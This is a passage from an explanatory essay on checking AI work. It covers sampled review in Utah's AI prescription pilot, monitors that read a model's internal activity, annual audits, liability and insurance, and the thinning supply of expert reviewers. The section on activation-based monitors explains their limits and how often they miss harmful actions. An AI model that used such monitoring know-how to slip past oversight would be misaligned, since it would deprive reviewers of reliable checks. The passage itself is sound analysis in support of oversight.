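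According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, reviewers then check a random 10% or so of renewals. At that rate, they would first see a repeated mistake on its tenth occurrence, on average. After about three months, the pilot was still in its first stage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents and no disagreements with clinicians rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". The ratings came from analyses that Doctronic provided.

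### Reading a model's internal activity

Some monitors analyse a model's internal activity instead of its output. This activity consists of the numbers the model computes to produce each token. One type of monitor looks for patterns that accompanied bad behaviour in earlier examples. Another translates the activity into readable text. Both depend on a pattern meaning the same thing in new situations as it did in the examples used to build the monitor.

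Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that tools for translating a model's internal activity are becoming the basis of monitors the company already runs in production. But the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. The team has also moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months.

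An unreliable monitor can still help reviewers decide where to look. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and a monitor flags 60% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest. It flags six harmful actions and about 500 harmless ones. Blocking every flagged action would interrupt a lot of good work and still let four harmful actions through. But a reviewer who reads all the flagged actions will see six harmful ones, while a random sample of the same size would contain about 0.5 on average. The monitor may also catch errors that text-reading checkers miss, but its developers would have to measure the overlap to find out.

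### Audits, liability and insurance

A company that oversees its own models has an interest in finding them safe. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced AI to undergo independent audits every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in state law.

Who chooses and pays the auditor can greatly affect how accurate an audit is. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors. The experiment assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited then polluted less. An annual AI audit could have the same weakness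 if developers pick their own auditors.

Utah's AI office audits the pilots itself and verifies the key figures in each company's monthly report. But it didn't always consult the people best placed to spot medical risks. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately, objecting that the pilot had gone ahead without the board being consulted. The AI office now describes the board's scrutiny as useful and says a working group from the board reviews new proposals.

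Liability gives companies a reason to check even when they aren't being audited. In Utah, every AI-issued prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, and companies can't broadly disclaim responsibility for medical harm. Before enrolling a patient, they must self-insure or buy cover that explicitly includes AI risks. Catalini and colleagues expect such guarantees to become a separate business, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service".

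A good checking record can also lower insurance premiums. Suppose a system writes 10,000 prescriptions a year and each wrong one costs $2,000. After 300 clean checks, an insurer can't rule out 100 wrong prescriptions a year, or $200,000 in claims. After 3,000 clean checks, the worst case falls to $20,000 in claims. The extra 2,700 checks cost $54,000 at $20 each. If the insurer bases the premium on the worst case that the record allows, the extra checks pay for themselves within the year.

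Shared errors make AI harder to insure. If 1,000 clinics each have an independent 1% annual chance of a $1 million claim, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than twenty. If they all use a model that has a 1% annual chance of failing everywhere at once, the insurer will see no claims in most years and $1 billion in claims in a bad one. Insurers would usually spread the risk by covering clinics that use different models, but the overlap in errors between models that Kim and colleagues measured suggests this may help less than it seems.

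### Where future checkers will come from

Critiques, samples and audits all rely on people who can tell good work from bad, and most of those people learned to do so by doing the work. When automation takes over that work, juniors lose the practice, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Missing Junior Loop". Experts' corrections add to the problem by helping train systems to do the work that remains (the "Codifier's Curse").

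A shortage of experts would take years to appear. Suppose a firm has 100 reviewers, loses 5% of them a year, and replaces them with juniors who have trained for eight years. If it starts hiring 16% fewer juniors, the number of reviewers stays at 100 for the first eight years. It falls to about 94 over the next ten years and eventually settles at 84.

The evidence that fewer people are starting out is mixed. *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* (Wu, 2026), a talk at a California state senator's town hall, gives a 16% fall in early-career hiring in occupations exposed to AI, relative to other work. That figure matches the estimate by Brynjolfsson and co-authors, but they measured employment among workers aged 22 to 25, not hiring. By contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers to official records up to 2024 and found that chatbots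 had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations. That result covers an early period, and an average across all workers could hide a fall in jobs for beginners.

Experienced people can lose skills too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI assistance. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so heavier workloads or differences between patients may explain part of the drop.

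Chandra and colleagues write that some of their 50 theoretical physics problems would until recently have made good first research projects. Now that an agent can solve them for a few dollars, they think supervisors should assign them only if everyone understands they are for practice. A student can still learn from the calculation, but will no longer get an original result that could help start a career.

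Wu recommends apprenticeships in checking, along with practice on simulated cases. A trainee could review AI work that contains known errors and find out immediately which ones they missed and what share they caught. This would teach them to recognise mistakes somebody has already found, but to learn to spot new ones they would probably still need to do some of the work themselves, even when a model could do it faster. A firm that pays for this training may lose the trainee to a competitor, so firms are likely to provide less of it than the economy needs. Catalini and colleagues want governments to help make simulated practice widely available.
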